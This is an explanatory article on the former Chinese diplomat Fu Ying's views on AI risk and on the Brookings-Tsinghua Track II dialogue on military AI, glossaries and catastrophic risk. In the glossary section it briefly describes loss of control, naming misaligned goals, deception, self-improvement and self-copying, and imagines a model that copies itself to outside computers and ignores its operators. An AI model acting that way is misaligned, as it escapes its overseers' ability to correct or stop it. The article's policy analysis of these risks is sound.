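# Fu Ying and other Chinese foreign-policy figures on AI risk and US-China dialogue

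## Who Fu Ying is and what she first wrote about AI

Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs who has written and spoken since 2018 about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and what China and the United States could do to limit them. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chinese leaders, serving diplomats and policy scholars have also taken up the subject. China and the United States build most of the world's strongest AI systems, so rules that either country rejects would leave much of the technology unregulated. Fu's background is in diplomacy rather than computer science, which affects what she counts as a danger.

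### Career and standing

Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and spent much of her career on Asia. According to her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*, she worked on the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992 and at the embassy in Indonesia in 1997. She became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998 and head of the ministry's Asian department in 2000. She was ambassador to Australia from 2004 to 2007 and to Britain from 2007 to 2009, then a vice minister until 2013. For the next five years she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and served as the congress's spokesperson. She became the committee's vice-chair in 2018.

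She still held that last post when she wrote her first essays on AI, so "retired" then described only her ministry career. The word fits better by the time she published *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, when her editors introduced her by her former offices and her chair at CISS.

Tsinghua is a state university, but a scholar there does not speak for the ministry. Fu can therefore hold talks with retired American officers, make a proposal that no government has adopted, or admit a fault on the Chinese side. She admitted one in November 2019, in a speech that CISS later posted in Chinese and English as Fu's *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020) ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum"). She said China should issue proper translations of its major documents so that foreigners read its intentions correctly. The admission was small, since she criticized how China explained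 its policy but not the policy itself. She also said "when we launch major domestic documents", where "we" refers to the Chinese authorities.

Foreign analysts have read her in that light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported on a keynote she gave in July 2018 at China's largest conference on international relations. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI posed a threat to mankind, and she called for cooperation to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". CNAS (2019) cited the speech as an example of the worries that "Chinese officials" had begun to express about an AI arms race. That goes a little far if it suggests she was stating a government position. A fairer reading is that her words show what the Chinese authorities are content for foreigners to hear, without committing them to any policy.

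### Some terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, through misuse, war or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Application risk is the harm AI systems do in everyday use, such as fraud, bias, or failures in finance and health care. Fu used nearly the same phrase, 技术应用中的风险 ("risks in applying the technology"), in Paris in 2025, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

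The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for preventing harm that a system does by itself, and "security" for protection against hostile people and states. In her November 2019 speech, Fu used *anquan* in a list of government principles, where the English text has "security and controllability". She used it again near the end, where the English text has her calling for common rules for "safe, reliable and responsible AI". The Chinese there could also be translated as "secure", which would make her seem to want AI that enemies cannot attack or steal, rather than AI that does not go wrong.

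Track I dialogue means official talks between governments. Track II dialogue brings together scholars, former officials and retired officers, and binds no government. Fu and Allen (2020) simply call it "unofficial" in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Zhu Rongsheng, an invited expert at CISS, argued on the website China-US Focus in April 2024 that Track II talks can help the two countries avoid security risks and can supply ideas for international norms that governments may take up later.

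### The paper of April 2019

Fu set out her approach in Chinese before English. The *Quarterly Journal of International Politics* published her "A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of AI on International Relations" on 10 April 2019, and the first research report CISS issued was a study by her on the same theme. According to CISS's English listing for the report, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), her thesis is that AI will affect the international order through that order's "configuration", roughly the distribution of power among states, and its norms.

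She began by writing that discussion of AI and world politics had to be "limited to the AI technologies and relevant applications that we know of". By this she meant deep learning on large amounts of data, with computing power, algorithms and data as its three elements. She advised against dwelling on what future systems might do. The passage reached English-language readers through the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper that draws on her work several times.

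A decent argument for this limit is that negotiators need to be able to say what a rule covers, which is hard even for existing AI. The same discussion paper cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who thought arms control for AI was "in its infancy" partly because states would struggle to define the technologies and monitor compliance. A treaty about machines that nobody can yet describe would be harder still. But loss of control is mostly a worry about systems more capable than those of 2019, so Fu's rule excludes it from discussion before anyone has weighed the evidence for it.

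People in Chinese policy circles also knew of this worry. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that AI is a more serious threat than nuclear weapons or environmental disaster. A text that DigiChina presented to English readers in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* divides opinion into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", the latter of which holds that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and may set off a third world war. Fu had this material, or could easily have found it, but chose to begin with other concerns.

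She did discuss war, and expected a country's technical lead in AI to turn quickly into an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. She also thought the extent and form of AI's military effects were very uncertain, and warned that without a view of the whole, states might build "a new Maginot line", a reference to the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A state that believes both claims has a strong reason to race but little idea which direction to take. Fu proposed studying military AI as a whole before responding to it.

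CISS also proposed six principles for AI in this period: well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. The centre conceded that they were vague and abstract, and that refining them with foreign experts would take time.

### One speech, two essays

On 21 November 2019 Fu spoke at the New Economy Forum at Yanqi Lake, Beijing, on a panel with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Two English essays came out of this one speech, so counting them as separate statements overstates how much she said in these months.

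China-US Focus published the fuller version, Fu's *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), on 17 December 2019. It follows the speech almost sentence by sentence. The other, CISS's *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* (2020), is a shorter newspaper version. Its web copy is dated 14 April 2020, but that looks like the upload date, because CISS put the transcript of the speech online the same day. A closing note describes the piece as an edited version of her remarks "on November 21", and the text mentions "February" and "August", all without a year. The piece was therefore almost certainly printed in the last weeks of 2019, probably in the *South China Morning Post*, whose illustrator Craig Stephens drew the picture.

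Fu began by setting aside the most alarming possibility. She said "super smart" AI was "still a far reach for mankind", though AI had already surpassed people in some narrow fields. She gave no estimate in years and no reasons, only the phrase "we all know". She organised the rest of the piece around whether the two countries would face the technology together or "turn each other into enemies", which she said they had to decide before they could discuss its future. The United States and the Soviet Union, she wrote, went through crises that threatened mankind with doom before they reached some arrangement for restraint, and she asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time. Others in Beijing were considering the same comparison. *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn't* (An Gang, 2019), published on the same website that day, described Chinese scholars of US relations cramming on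 both the Cold War and new technologies such as AI.

Fu next spoke about Chinese regulation, and nearly everything she described concerns application risk. She said legislators usually wait for society to agree before they write a rule, but AI needs governing as soon as someone puts it to use. She described eight principles from a government expert committee, including fairness, privacy, and "security and controllability", and a plan for 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test them. She also cited a section of the Civil Code that required consent for the use of personal information and protected biometric data, and new rules on children's data online.

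Decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two economies and their technology, worried her more. Chinese and American researchers had written some 4,000 AI papers together between 2013 and 2017. American companies led in semiconductors, and China had the largest market of users, which let its developers improve their algorithms faster. She argued that if Washington forced a break, China would find other partners or build its own solutions, and American companies would lose influence. This argument is as much about commerce as safety, and it applies even if AI is harmless.

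Her chief example of misunderstanding was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which Beijing issued in July 2017. She argued that Americans feared China meant to dominate AI partly because they misread the plan, which aimed to make China one of the world's innovation centres by 2030, not the only one. Chinese has no articles, so the grammar permits her reading. But in her Chinese text, the 2030 goal also includes bringing the country's AI theory, technology and applications to a world-leading level overall (总体达到世界领先水平), which gave Americans a separate reason to worry. The English versions are milder. The transcript translates this part of the goal as a "move to the forefront", and the China-US Focus essay omits it.

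The China-US Focus essay is mostly about relations between the two countries, which take up about 12 of its 20 paragraphs, including the passages on decoupling and misreading. About five paragraphs deal with Chinese regulation, and two touch on what AI itself might become. In one of those two, Fu reported Kissinger's fear that AI could end the age of enlightenment, which she called a powerful argument but did not pursue. The newspaper version omits Kissinger. Neither essay uses the words "weapon" or "military", although she had written about both subjects in April. The only reference to machines beyond human control is the word "controllability" in a list of eight principles.

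Fu's training as a diplomat helped her notice that a badly translated policy document can worsen a rivalry, and that national rules are weak when AI research and companies cross borders. A purely technical account of AI risk can miss both points. But in these essays she treated risks as important mainly because of what two governments might do to each other. She did not ask how a system could fail in a way its makers cannot reverse, what a developer should test before release, or what a small group without government backing might do with AI. Friendly relations between China and the United States would reduce most of the dangers she described, but would not by themselves reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

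Her Cold War example also fits poorly with her proposed order, in which countries settle whether they are enemies before they agree on restraint. Washington and Moscow agreed on restraint while they were enemies, because both faced the same danger.

### The speech of December 2020

On 18 December 2020, Fu spoke at Tsinghua University's first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. She was honorary dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance, which hosted the forum with support from the United Nations Development Programme, according to the university's report (2020). Her session presented early results from a joint project with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (CISS, 2020).

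This time Fu spoke about weapons. Sarah Zheng reported in *China-US relations*, for the *South China Morning Post*, that Fu said experts thought countries needed "an appropriate governance path" because "the weaponisation of artificial intelligence is inevitable". Fu hoped for "a very inclusive international governance committee" that would work out norms through joint research and discussion, and called this "very necessary and urgent".

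"Inevitable" is a strong word from someone who had stressed uncertainty 20 months before, even if she attributed it to experts. If armies are certain to arm themselves with AI, diplomats can no longer negotiate a general ban, only which weapons are allowed, against which targets and under whose command. An inclusive committee also suits China's interests, since a country that has a seat from the beginning does not have to accept rules that others wrote, though neither point makes the proposal a bad one.

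Relations between Beijing and Washington had worsened since the 2019 speech, which by Fu's earlier logic should have made agreement on AI harder. But she now treated the danger as a reason to start anyway. She still worried mainly about the people who controlled the weapons. She came closest to addressing loss of control in the unofficial talks with Brookings behind the speech, where, Zheng reported, the two sides had discussed human oversight of AI-enabled military platforms.

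## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The unofficial talks behind Fu's December 2020 speech began in October 2019, a month before she spoke at Yanqi Lake. She and John Allen, then president of Brookings, initially led the talks. Allen is a retired Marine general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. Fu and Allen agreed to keep the discussions confidential until the end of 2020, which may be why her essays of late 2019 do not mention weapons.

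### How the talks began and who takes part

Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue at Brookings, explained the motive at a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He recalled that around 2018, AI's victory over the best human players of the board game Go had alarmed people, and there was talk of an arms race in both capitals. He feared that two countries arming without any contact might stumble into a war neither wanted. He also thought that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between two powers before reaching everyone else, and he hoped norms for AI would spread the same way.

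Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave the Chinese account of how the dialogue began. Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a session on AI in July 2019, after which Brookings asked Fu whether the two countries' experts could meet regularly. They first met in Beijing that October, then in Munich in February 2020, and then online during the pandemic.

Two private organizations funded the dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Since the pandemic, the teams have met in neutral countries. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and met again in Munich that February. The 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, drew more than 30 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 attended the 14th, in Munich in February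 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026), and it was still the most recent round as of June 2026.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, heads the American team. Xiao and Da Wei, the director of CISS, now appear to lead the Chinese one. Da spoke alongside Kahl in Dubai, and Xiao shared a stage in Geneva with former US official R. David Edelman, who discussed the event in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The Chinese side has a pool of some 20 to 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round.

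Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that China does not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons anyway, they have a reason to neglect safety too, and the same is true of Chinese beliefs about the United States. The memos weakened that reason, although they showed only what the experts understood, not what the two militaries did.

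Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution added scenarios and war games to the dialogue. They covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, disinformation, and the role AI might play in nuclear war. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and later put Chinese and American players on the same team.

### The essays of December 2020

The first publication was a pair of essays by Fu and Allen in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Fu again treated military AI as almost inevitable, this time without attributing the view to experts. She thought a total ban on AI weapons would take too long to negotiate, and wanted countries to apply existing international law to them instead.

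Fu Ying's worries were more technical than in 2019. She worried that AI weapons might strike more widely than their users intended, and that an enemy might contaminate the training data so that commanders received false reconnaissance. She also thought machines lacked the common sense to work well with people in a crisis.

The teams discussed whether to put certain targets off limits or create "AI-free zones", but neither author named a target or a place in their essays. Fu asked only that countries limit the damage from each strike, to spare civilians and avoid widening the war.

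She was more specific about data, saying that militaries should collect enough training data, do so lawfully, label it accurately, and check whether anyone has tampered with it. Allen suggested that countries could agree not to corrupt each other's data in ways that would make a weapon mistake civilians for soldiers.

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules could specify what people must do at each level. Both teams agreed that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Fu also wanted countries to prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this prohibition would cover every such system, because she had just written that no current approach to AI accurately reflects human responsibility. She is unlikely to have meant a total ban if she thought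 militarization was inevitable.

Fu reported that both sides wanted restraint to save humankind from "catastrophic damages". She meant damage from weapons that cause excessive harm or escalate a conflict, and from hackers who get hold of the technology. She did not discuss AI systems escaping their makers' control outside a war. Neither author proposed a rule about nuclear launch decisions, though such a rule became the dialogue's best-known point of agreement.

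### Two glossaries and the meaning of "loss of control"

The participants soon found that they used the same words to mean different things. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks.

The dialogue produced two glossaries, both published in August 2024: Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Yifan Xu (2025) wrote of only one "shared glossary" in the *China Daily* article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings in spring 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, explained that the teams preferred to compare each country's own definitions rather than include only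 the few that both sides could accept.

The term "loss of control" shows why this was sensible. The Brookings experts define it as a context in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Its causes, they say, include misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and an ability to deceive, to improve itself or to copy itself.

The military lawyer Li Qiang wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li counts a system as out of control if people cannot effectively oversee it or intervene, or if it simply fails to operate as they intended. He also includes a different kind of case, in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons.

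Suppose the two governments promised to report every loss-of-control incident to each other. Both definitions would cover a model that copied itself to outside computers and ignored its operators. Only the Chinese definition would clearly cover a drone that chose the wrong target but turned back when its operator recalled it. The Chinese definition would also cover a chatbot that taught a terrorist chemistry on request, which Americans would usually call misuse. Beijing could then accuse Washington of hiding incidents that Washington had never agreed to report.

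The remedies also differ. The American definition points towards tests for deception and reliable ways to shut a system down. Li's list adds filters on what a model accepts and produces, and controls on who uses it and for what. On his reading, a promise to prevent loss of control might even mean restricting open-source AI, models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall a model that terrorists have already copied.

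The two sides agreed on human oversight in 2020, but there was a similar gap between their definitions of autonomous weapons. The American glossary counts any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary follows Beijing's official position, which calls weapons "unacceptable" only if they have five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it is activated. A fully autonomous weapon with an off switch could therefore fall outside the Chinese prohibition, though China would still want rules for it.

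### The joint paper and the report of June 2026

The teams next published *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which is a joint paper in a loose sense. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, proposed a framework, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS each wrote a response. Sisson divided a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, an AI-enabled platform acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI weapons that can also fail.

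Governments cannot prepare for every such crisis, so they must choose which to address first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but Sisson pointed out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the technologies closest to deployment. She admitted that there was no basis for thinking any of these methods better than the others.

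Kahl proposed the most concrete measures. The two militaries could announce exercises with drone swarms in advance and exchange documents on how they test AI, though not the code. They could require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He acknowledged that compliance would be hard to check. An inspector cannot easily tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not, and a country that opened its systems enough to prove compliance might expose them to spies.

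The June 2026 report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), came out after the Chinese and US leaders had agreed to resume official talks on AI. Its five essays by Chinese scholars cover AI safety, wider cooperation, the two countries' routes to more general AI, military AI and disinformation. Fu did not write any of them.

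Qi Haotian of Peking University made the most useful proposal, a crisis channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. They would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the trouble began, which sector it affected, and how confident they were about who caused it. This would require much less trust than an arms-control treaty.

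### From weapons to catastrophic risk

The agenda has moved far from battlefield uses of AI. In spring 2024 Hass and Kahl wanted governments to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, and the release of dangerous pathogens. At the Munich round of February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Dubai round covered how to rank AI risks and what "loss of control" means. The 2026 Munich round returned to both subjects and added the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

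Six Chinese scholars followed up on that last subject in a March 2026 CISS report. In her essay, Xiao described broad international agreement that disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term dangers, and that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is less likely but would be extremely serious. She found disagreement over whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effects on the whole system.

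Under the American glossary's definition, a catastrophe must permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. In the United States, 20% is nearly 70 million people. A misfired drone would not cause harm on that scale unless it started a much larger war, so in its early years the dialogue addressed catastrophic risk mainly by discussing escalation between two nuclear powers. Loss of control and biological misuse became regular subjects only in about 2025. Even in the June 2026 report, only Xiao's and Qi's essays are mainly about dangers on this scale, and the other three give more space to development, public services or false information.

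The change may have been slow partly because the teams expected different things of the technology. Hass noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Lu Chuanying said in January 2025 that he did not think current methods would lead to AGI, though Xiao replied that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely among themselves. Schneider thought the definition mattered less than what leaders believed, because leaders who think a system is good enough to make decisions about war may hand those decisions over to it whether or not it is AGI.

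### Has it influenced governments?

If the dialogue influenced the two governments, it most likely did so on the rule that people, not AI, must control the use of nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl reported in spring 2024 that the two teams shared this understanding, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that November. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl said he was proud of this sequence but did not claim that the dialogue had caused the presidents' statement. Forrest did make a similar claim, and credited the glossary. His claim cannot be right as he put it, because the experts had announced their agreement on nuclear weapons months before they published any glossary.

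The dialogue may still have helped. Its members had tested the idea on each other, and a president risks less by proposing something the other side's experts already accept. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, which gives its scholars a way to pass ideas to officials. But the idea could also have reached the dialogue from the US government, since Kahl had served in the administration that later agreed to the statement. Officials from the two countries had also held their own talks on AI in May 2024. Settling the question would require a draft that the scholars passed to the negotiators, or an official who remembered using their work.

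Such evidence will always be scarce, because Track II talks give governments "total deniability", which Edelman counts as an advantage. Governments can listen to an idea, drop it without embarrassment, or adopt it without saying where it came from. That is a fair reason to hold the talks, but it also lets participants hint at influence with little risk of being disproved. Qi wrote in the June 2026 report that Track II talks had produced "tangible policy impact", but gave no example. He also dated the leaders' nuclear statement to December 2024, though it was made in November.

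Some evidence also suggests that the dialogue's influence was weak. Hass and Kahl published advice for the official talks of May 2024 only weeks beforehand, after nine rounds of their own dialogue. Hass later called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different expectations.

Edelman's other claim, that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, is better supported. The talks survived the pandemic and a change of American president, although Xiao said that new sanctions made them harder. The "high trust" Meserole described was among the participants, who had got to know each other over dinners. The governments could still distrust each other while both wanting to avoid an accidental war. The dialogue has also made progress without settling whether the two countries are enemies, a question that in 2019 Fu had wanted decided first.

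### Criticisms and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from a participant, Sun, the CISS fellow who later responded to Sisson's paper. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, he and Xu Yanzi complained that most people in Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, with few scientists or company representatives (Xu and Sun, 2024). They thought scientists would bring practical knowledge of testing and make the discussion less political.

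The choice of former Pentagon officials and military lawyers made sense in 2019 for discussing who authorises a strike, but it is harder to defend now that the agenda includes deceptive models and engineered pathogens. Xu and Sun's suggestion that academic experts would avoid an "alarmist attitude" to existential risk is less convincing, because Yoshua Bengio, an academic scientist whose international safety report CISS scholars cite repeatedly, is one of the people most worried about that risk.

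Sceptics also object that the participants cannot bind anyone. Edelman agrees but replies that serving officials have no time for 100-hour discussions and welcome ideas from people who do. Xiao thinks scholars should do preparatory work while governments are not ready to talk.

The participants may not know what their own militaries will do. Schneider told the webinar that nobody present could speak for either military. She added that Washington had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China. Beijing has published position papers, as Qi pointed out, but an American planner can learn little from general principles about how a Chinese commander would use a particular weapon.

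The talks could also do harm by giving away too much. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two dangers. Participants might share knowledge that helps others build more capable systems, since some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. They might also reveal how advanced their country is, either to build trust or by accident, for instance while discussing where its companies invest. A rival could use that information to attack a weakness or to act more boldly.

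Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams recommended lower-risk subjects for the talks, such as how developers assess a model before release, which red lines countries should adopt, and how an AI accident might unfold. They did not conclude that the talks should stop. Most of what the Brookings and CISS teams have published fits their advice, and Kahl's proposal to exchange testing documents without code is similarly cautious. The memos on how AI fails are harder to judge. A general account of why image recognition makes mistakes reveals little, but a description of a particular weapon's mistakes would show an enemy how to defeat it.

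## Fu Ying at the Paris AI summit, February 2025

In February 2025, the same month as the dialogue's Munich round, Fu attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, a gathering of governments, companies and researchers. She warned there that machines might defeat humans, a danger she had barely discussed in her 2019 and 2020 essays.

### The panel

Fu spoke in a session on the science of AI safety at "Governing in the Age of AI", a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. The other speakers in the session were Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who had advised the Biden administration on AI. Fu also spoke at a closed-door dinner afterwards.

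The date of the panel discussion is uncertain. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives Monday 10 February, when the main summit opened. A note at the end of Fu's newspaper article gives 9 February. The earlier date fits better with the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, which places the discussion before the opening.

The BBC reported that Fu began by thanking Bengio for the "very, very long" International AI Safety Report. Bengio led the report, a survey of the evidence, and 96 experts co-wrote it. Fu said the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and she had not finished it. According to a summit report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, she suggested "TL:DR", internet shorthand for "too long, didn't read".

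The BBC called the exchanges heated, while CISS's Chinese account described a lively discussion that was serious but not without humour. Fu left out the jokes when she wrote up her remarks for the *South China Morning Post* in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). She praised the report, a long scientific survey, but the statement she singled out as thought-provoking was about politics: the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path people take.

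She was also franker on the panel than in her article. "The Chinese move faster [than the west] but it's full of problems," she said. She added that risky things happen when development is rapid, but gave no example. In the article, she wrote only that risks and challenges had emerged.

### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

Someone asked why China had no AI safety institute like the state bodies Britain and the United States had set up to study and test advanced models. Fu replied that China had an equivalent, a network founded with government support. She said that many Chinese ministries, institutes and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network let them all take part, share what they knew and join talks abroad.

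The network's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CISS's English summary puts "safety" before "development", as does the name Fu used in a later essay, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The word order proves little about priorities, but the English name better suits foreigners who want to hear about safety.

Her claim of equivalence is plausible for diplomacy, since foreign institutes need a Chinese counterpart to talk to. It is harder to assess for testing, because Fu did not say who would check a new Chinese model for dangerous abilities, or who could delay its release if it failed. In a loose network, each member can assume that another is doing the testing. A single institute would at least have a clear duty to test, although it too would need legal powers to stop a release.

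### Three levels of concern

Fu said people in China worried about AI on two levels, and then added a third of her own.

Fu first discussed the risks of applying AI. She said it had spread through finance, city management, health care and research, and that China urgently needed both regulation and technical fixes. The government was trying to balance innovation against risk, she said, and new companies were specialising in AI safety. Her remarks were close to what she had said in 2019. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had described a similar balance at Davos three weeks earlier, when he said he hoped AI would be a treasure cave rather than a Pandora's box.

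The next level Fu discussed was risk from the technology's future development. She said almost nothing here about what might go wrong, and instead listed steps China had taken. It had proposed a system for testing and grading AI risks in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit that year. It had also sponsored a UN resolution in July 2024, which more than 140 countries supported. The resolution is a poor example because it concerns capacity building, or helping countries develop and use AI, which may be worthwhile but does little to stop a dangerous system.

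Fu called geopolitical interference "a third level of concern". Fraud or a runaway system harms people directly, while a quarrel between governments makes both harder to prevent. Counting the quarrel as a safety problem allowed her to present American policy towards China as a danger to everyone. This suits Beijing, but it is also a fair point if the quarrel does keep safety researchers apart.

To illustrate her point, Fu Ying imagined a graph of the 2020s with one line for technological innovation and another for relations between China and the United States. In English, the line for relations falls until it crosses the line for innovation, but in CISS's Chinese text it only fluctuates (波动).

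She then argued that combining the two countries' strengths would be the best path to safe and responsible AI. American companies, she said, led in research and had enormous capital, while China led in applying AI and had the factories and the market. These strengths might make a partnership productive without making it safe, because better research, more money and more factories could just as easily spread a faulty system faster.

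### The dispute over open-source AI

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a powerful, cheap open-source model a few weeks before the summit. Fu argued that open-source AI was safer because more people could find and fix its faults. She said it also fitted the Chinese belief that technology should benefit the people, and that she worried more about the opacity of some large companies' models. The Chinese text refers to the large companies of "some countries" (有些国家), which makes it clearer that she meant American ones.

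Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open-source models, but conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI had not published. The BBC reported this as a comparison between two products, while Fu, in her article, turned it into a general admission that open-source architecture makes problems easier to identify. Bengio may well accept the general statement too, but he does not withdraw his objection in either account.

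Fu and Bengio were mostly talking about different dangers. Outsiders can examine a published model for hidden faults, as Fu said, but a criminal can keep an old copy, ignore later fixes and remove its safeguards. Openness therefore helps more against accidents than against deliberate misuse, especially of a very capable model.

Companies could also address Fu's complaint about opacity by letting independent testers examine their models without releasing them publicly. Fu admitted that open-source AI carried risks but did not discuss this option. CISS's own glossary later counted terrorist misuse as a loss of control, which made her position harder to defend.

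### AGI or generative AI?

In CISS's English summary, Fu says that China pays close attention to international discussion of "AGI risks", but her newspaper article refers to "the risks of generative AI". In February 2025, hundreds of millions of people were already using generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, while AGI was still a prospect.

The Chinese text makes clear that "AGI" means artificial general intelligence. It follows the abbreviation with the standard Chinese term, "AGI（通用人工智能）", and refers to "theoretical and technical" discussion of its risks. Most likely, somebody preparing the article expanded the abbreviation wrongly, though an editor may have wanted a more familiar term.

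The mistake matters because this was the one place where Fu named a future kind of AI as a source of risk. The word "generative" makes her second level of concern look much like her first. Even the correct version commits her to little, because she said that China was following the debate about AGI but did not say which side she found convincing.

### Will the machines win?

Fu's most striking remark in Paris was her recollection of telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 what would happen if countries cooperated on AI and what would happen if they did not. Some versions of the remark are much stronger than others. Zhao Ziwen reported it for the *South China Morning Post* in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, and the state broadcaster CGTN reported it in *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way* (2025).

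| Version | If China and the US cooperate | If countries stay at odds |
|---|---|---|
| CISS, Chinese | It "should be possible" for people to control the machines | The machines' chance of winning would be greater |
| CISS, English | "we'll find a way to keep AI under control" | Machines are "more likely to gain the upper hand" |
| Fu, newspaper article | "we should be able to find a way" | Machines are "more likely to gain the upper hand" |
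| Zhao | "they can always find a way to control the machine" | The chance of the machine winning "will be high" |
| CGTN | Only cooperation can rein in AI | AI "has the potential to beat humankind" |

The Chinese version makes the most cautious claim about cooperation, which is that it gives a reasonable hope of control. In CISS's English version, cooperation will bring control. Zhao's version makes the strongest claims about both control and defeat, since "always" rules out failure and a "high" chance of defeat is a stronger claim than a higher one. In CGTN's version, cooperation is necessary for control but might not be enough.

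None of these versions is a transcript. The Chinese text is also an edited summary, so it cannot show exactly what Fu said, and she may have used different words at the panel and the dinner. Nearly all the versions say that rivalry raises the chance of losing control and cooperation lowers it, so that is the safest reading. China-US Focus republished CISS's summary as Fu's *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (2025), a headline that includes only the point about cooperation.

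### The 2019 exchange with Kissinger

Fu's accounts also differ on where she said this. In the newspaper article, she said it at a discussion of AI safety that Kissinger and Eric Schmidt joined while in Beijing for the China Development Forum. In her later essay on Kissinger's book, she said it when she met both men at the New Economy Forum that November.

The Beijing event was almost certainly the New Economy Forum, where Fu spoke on an AI panel with Kissinger and Schmidt on 21 November 2019. Bloomberg's *New Economy Forum* confirms the event's dates and Kissinger's part in it, and China Daily's *Economic forum brings together global expertise* (2019) has a photograph of him speaking there that day. CISS's *China and the US Should Join Hands in AI Governance* (2020) describes another public discussion between Fu and Schmidt the following February, but it took place in Munich.

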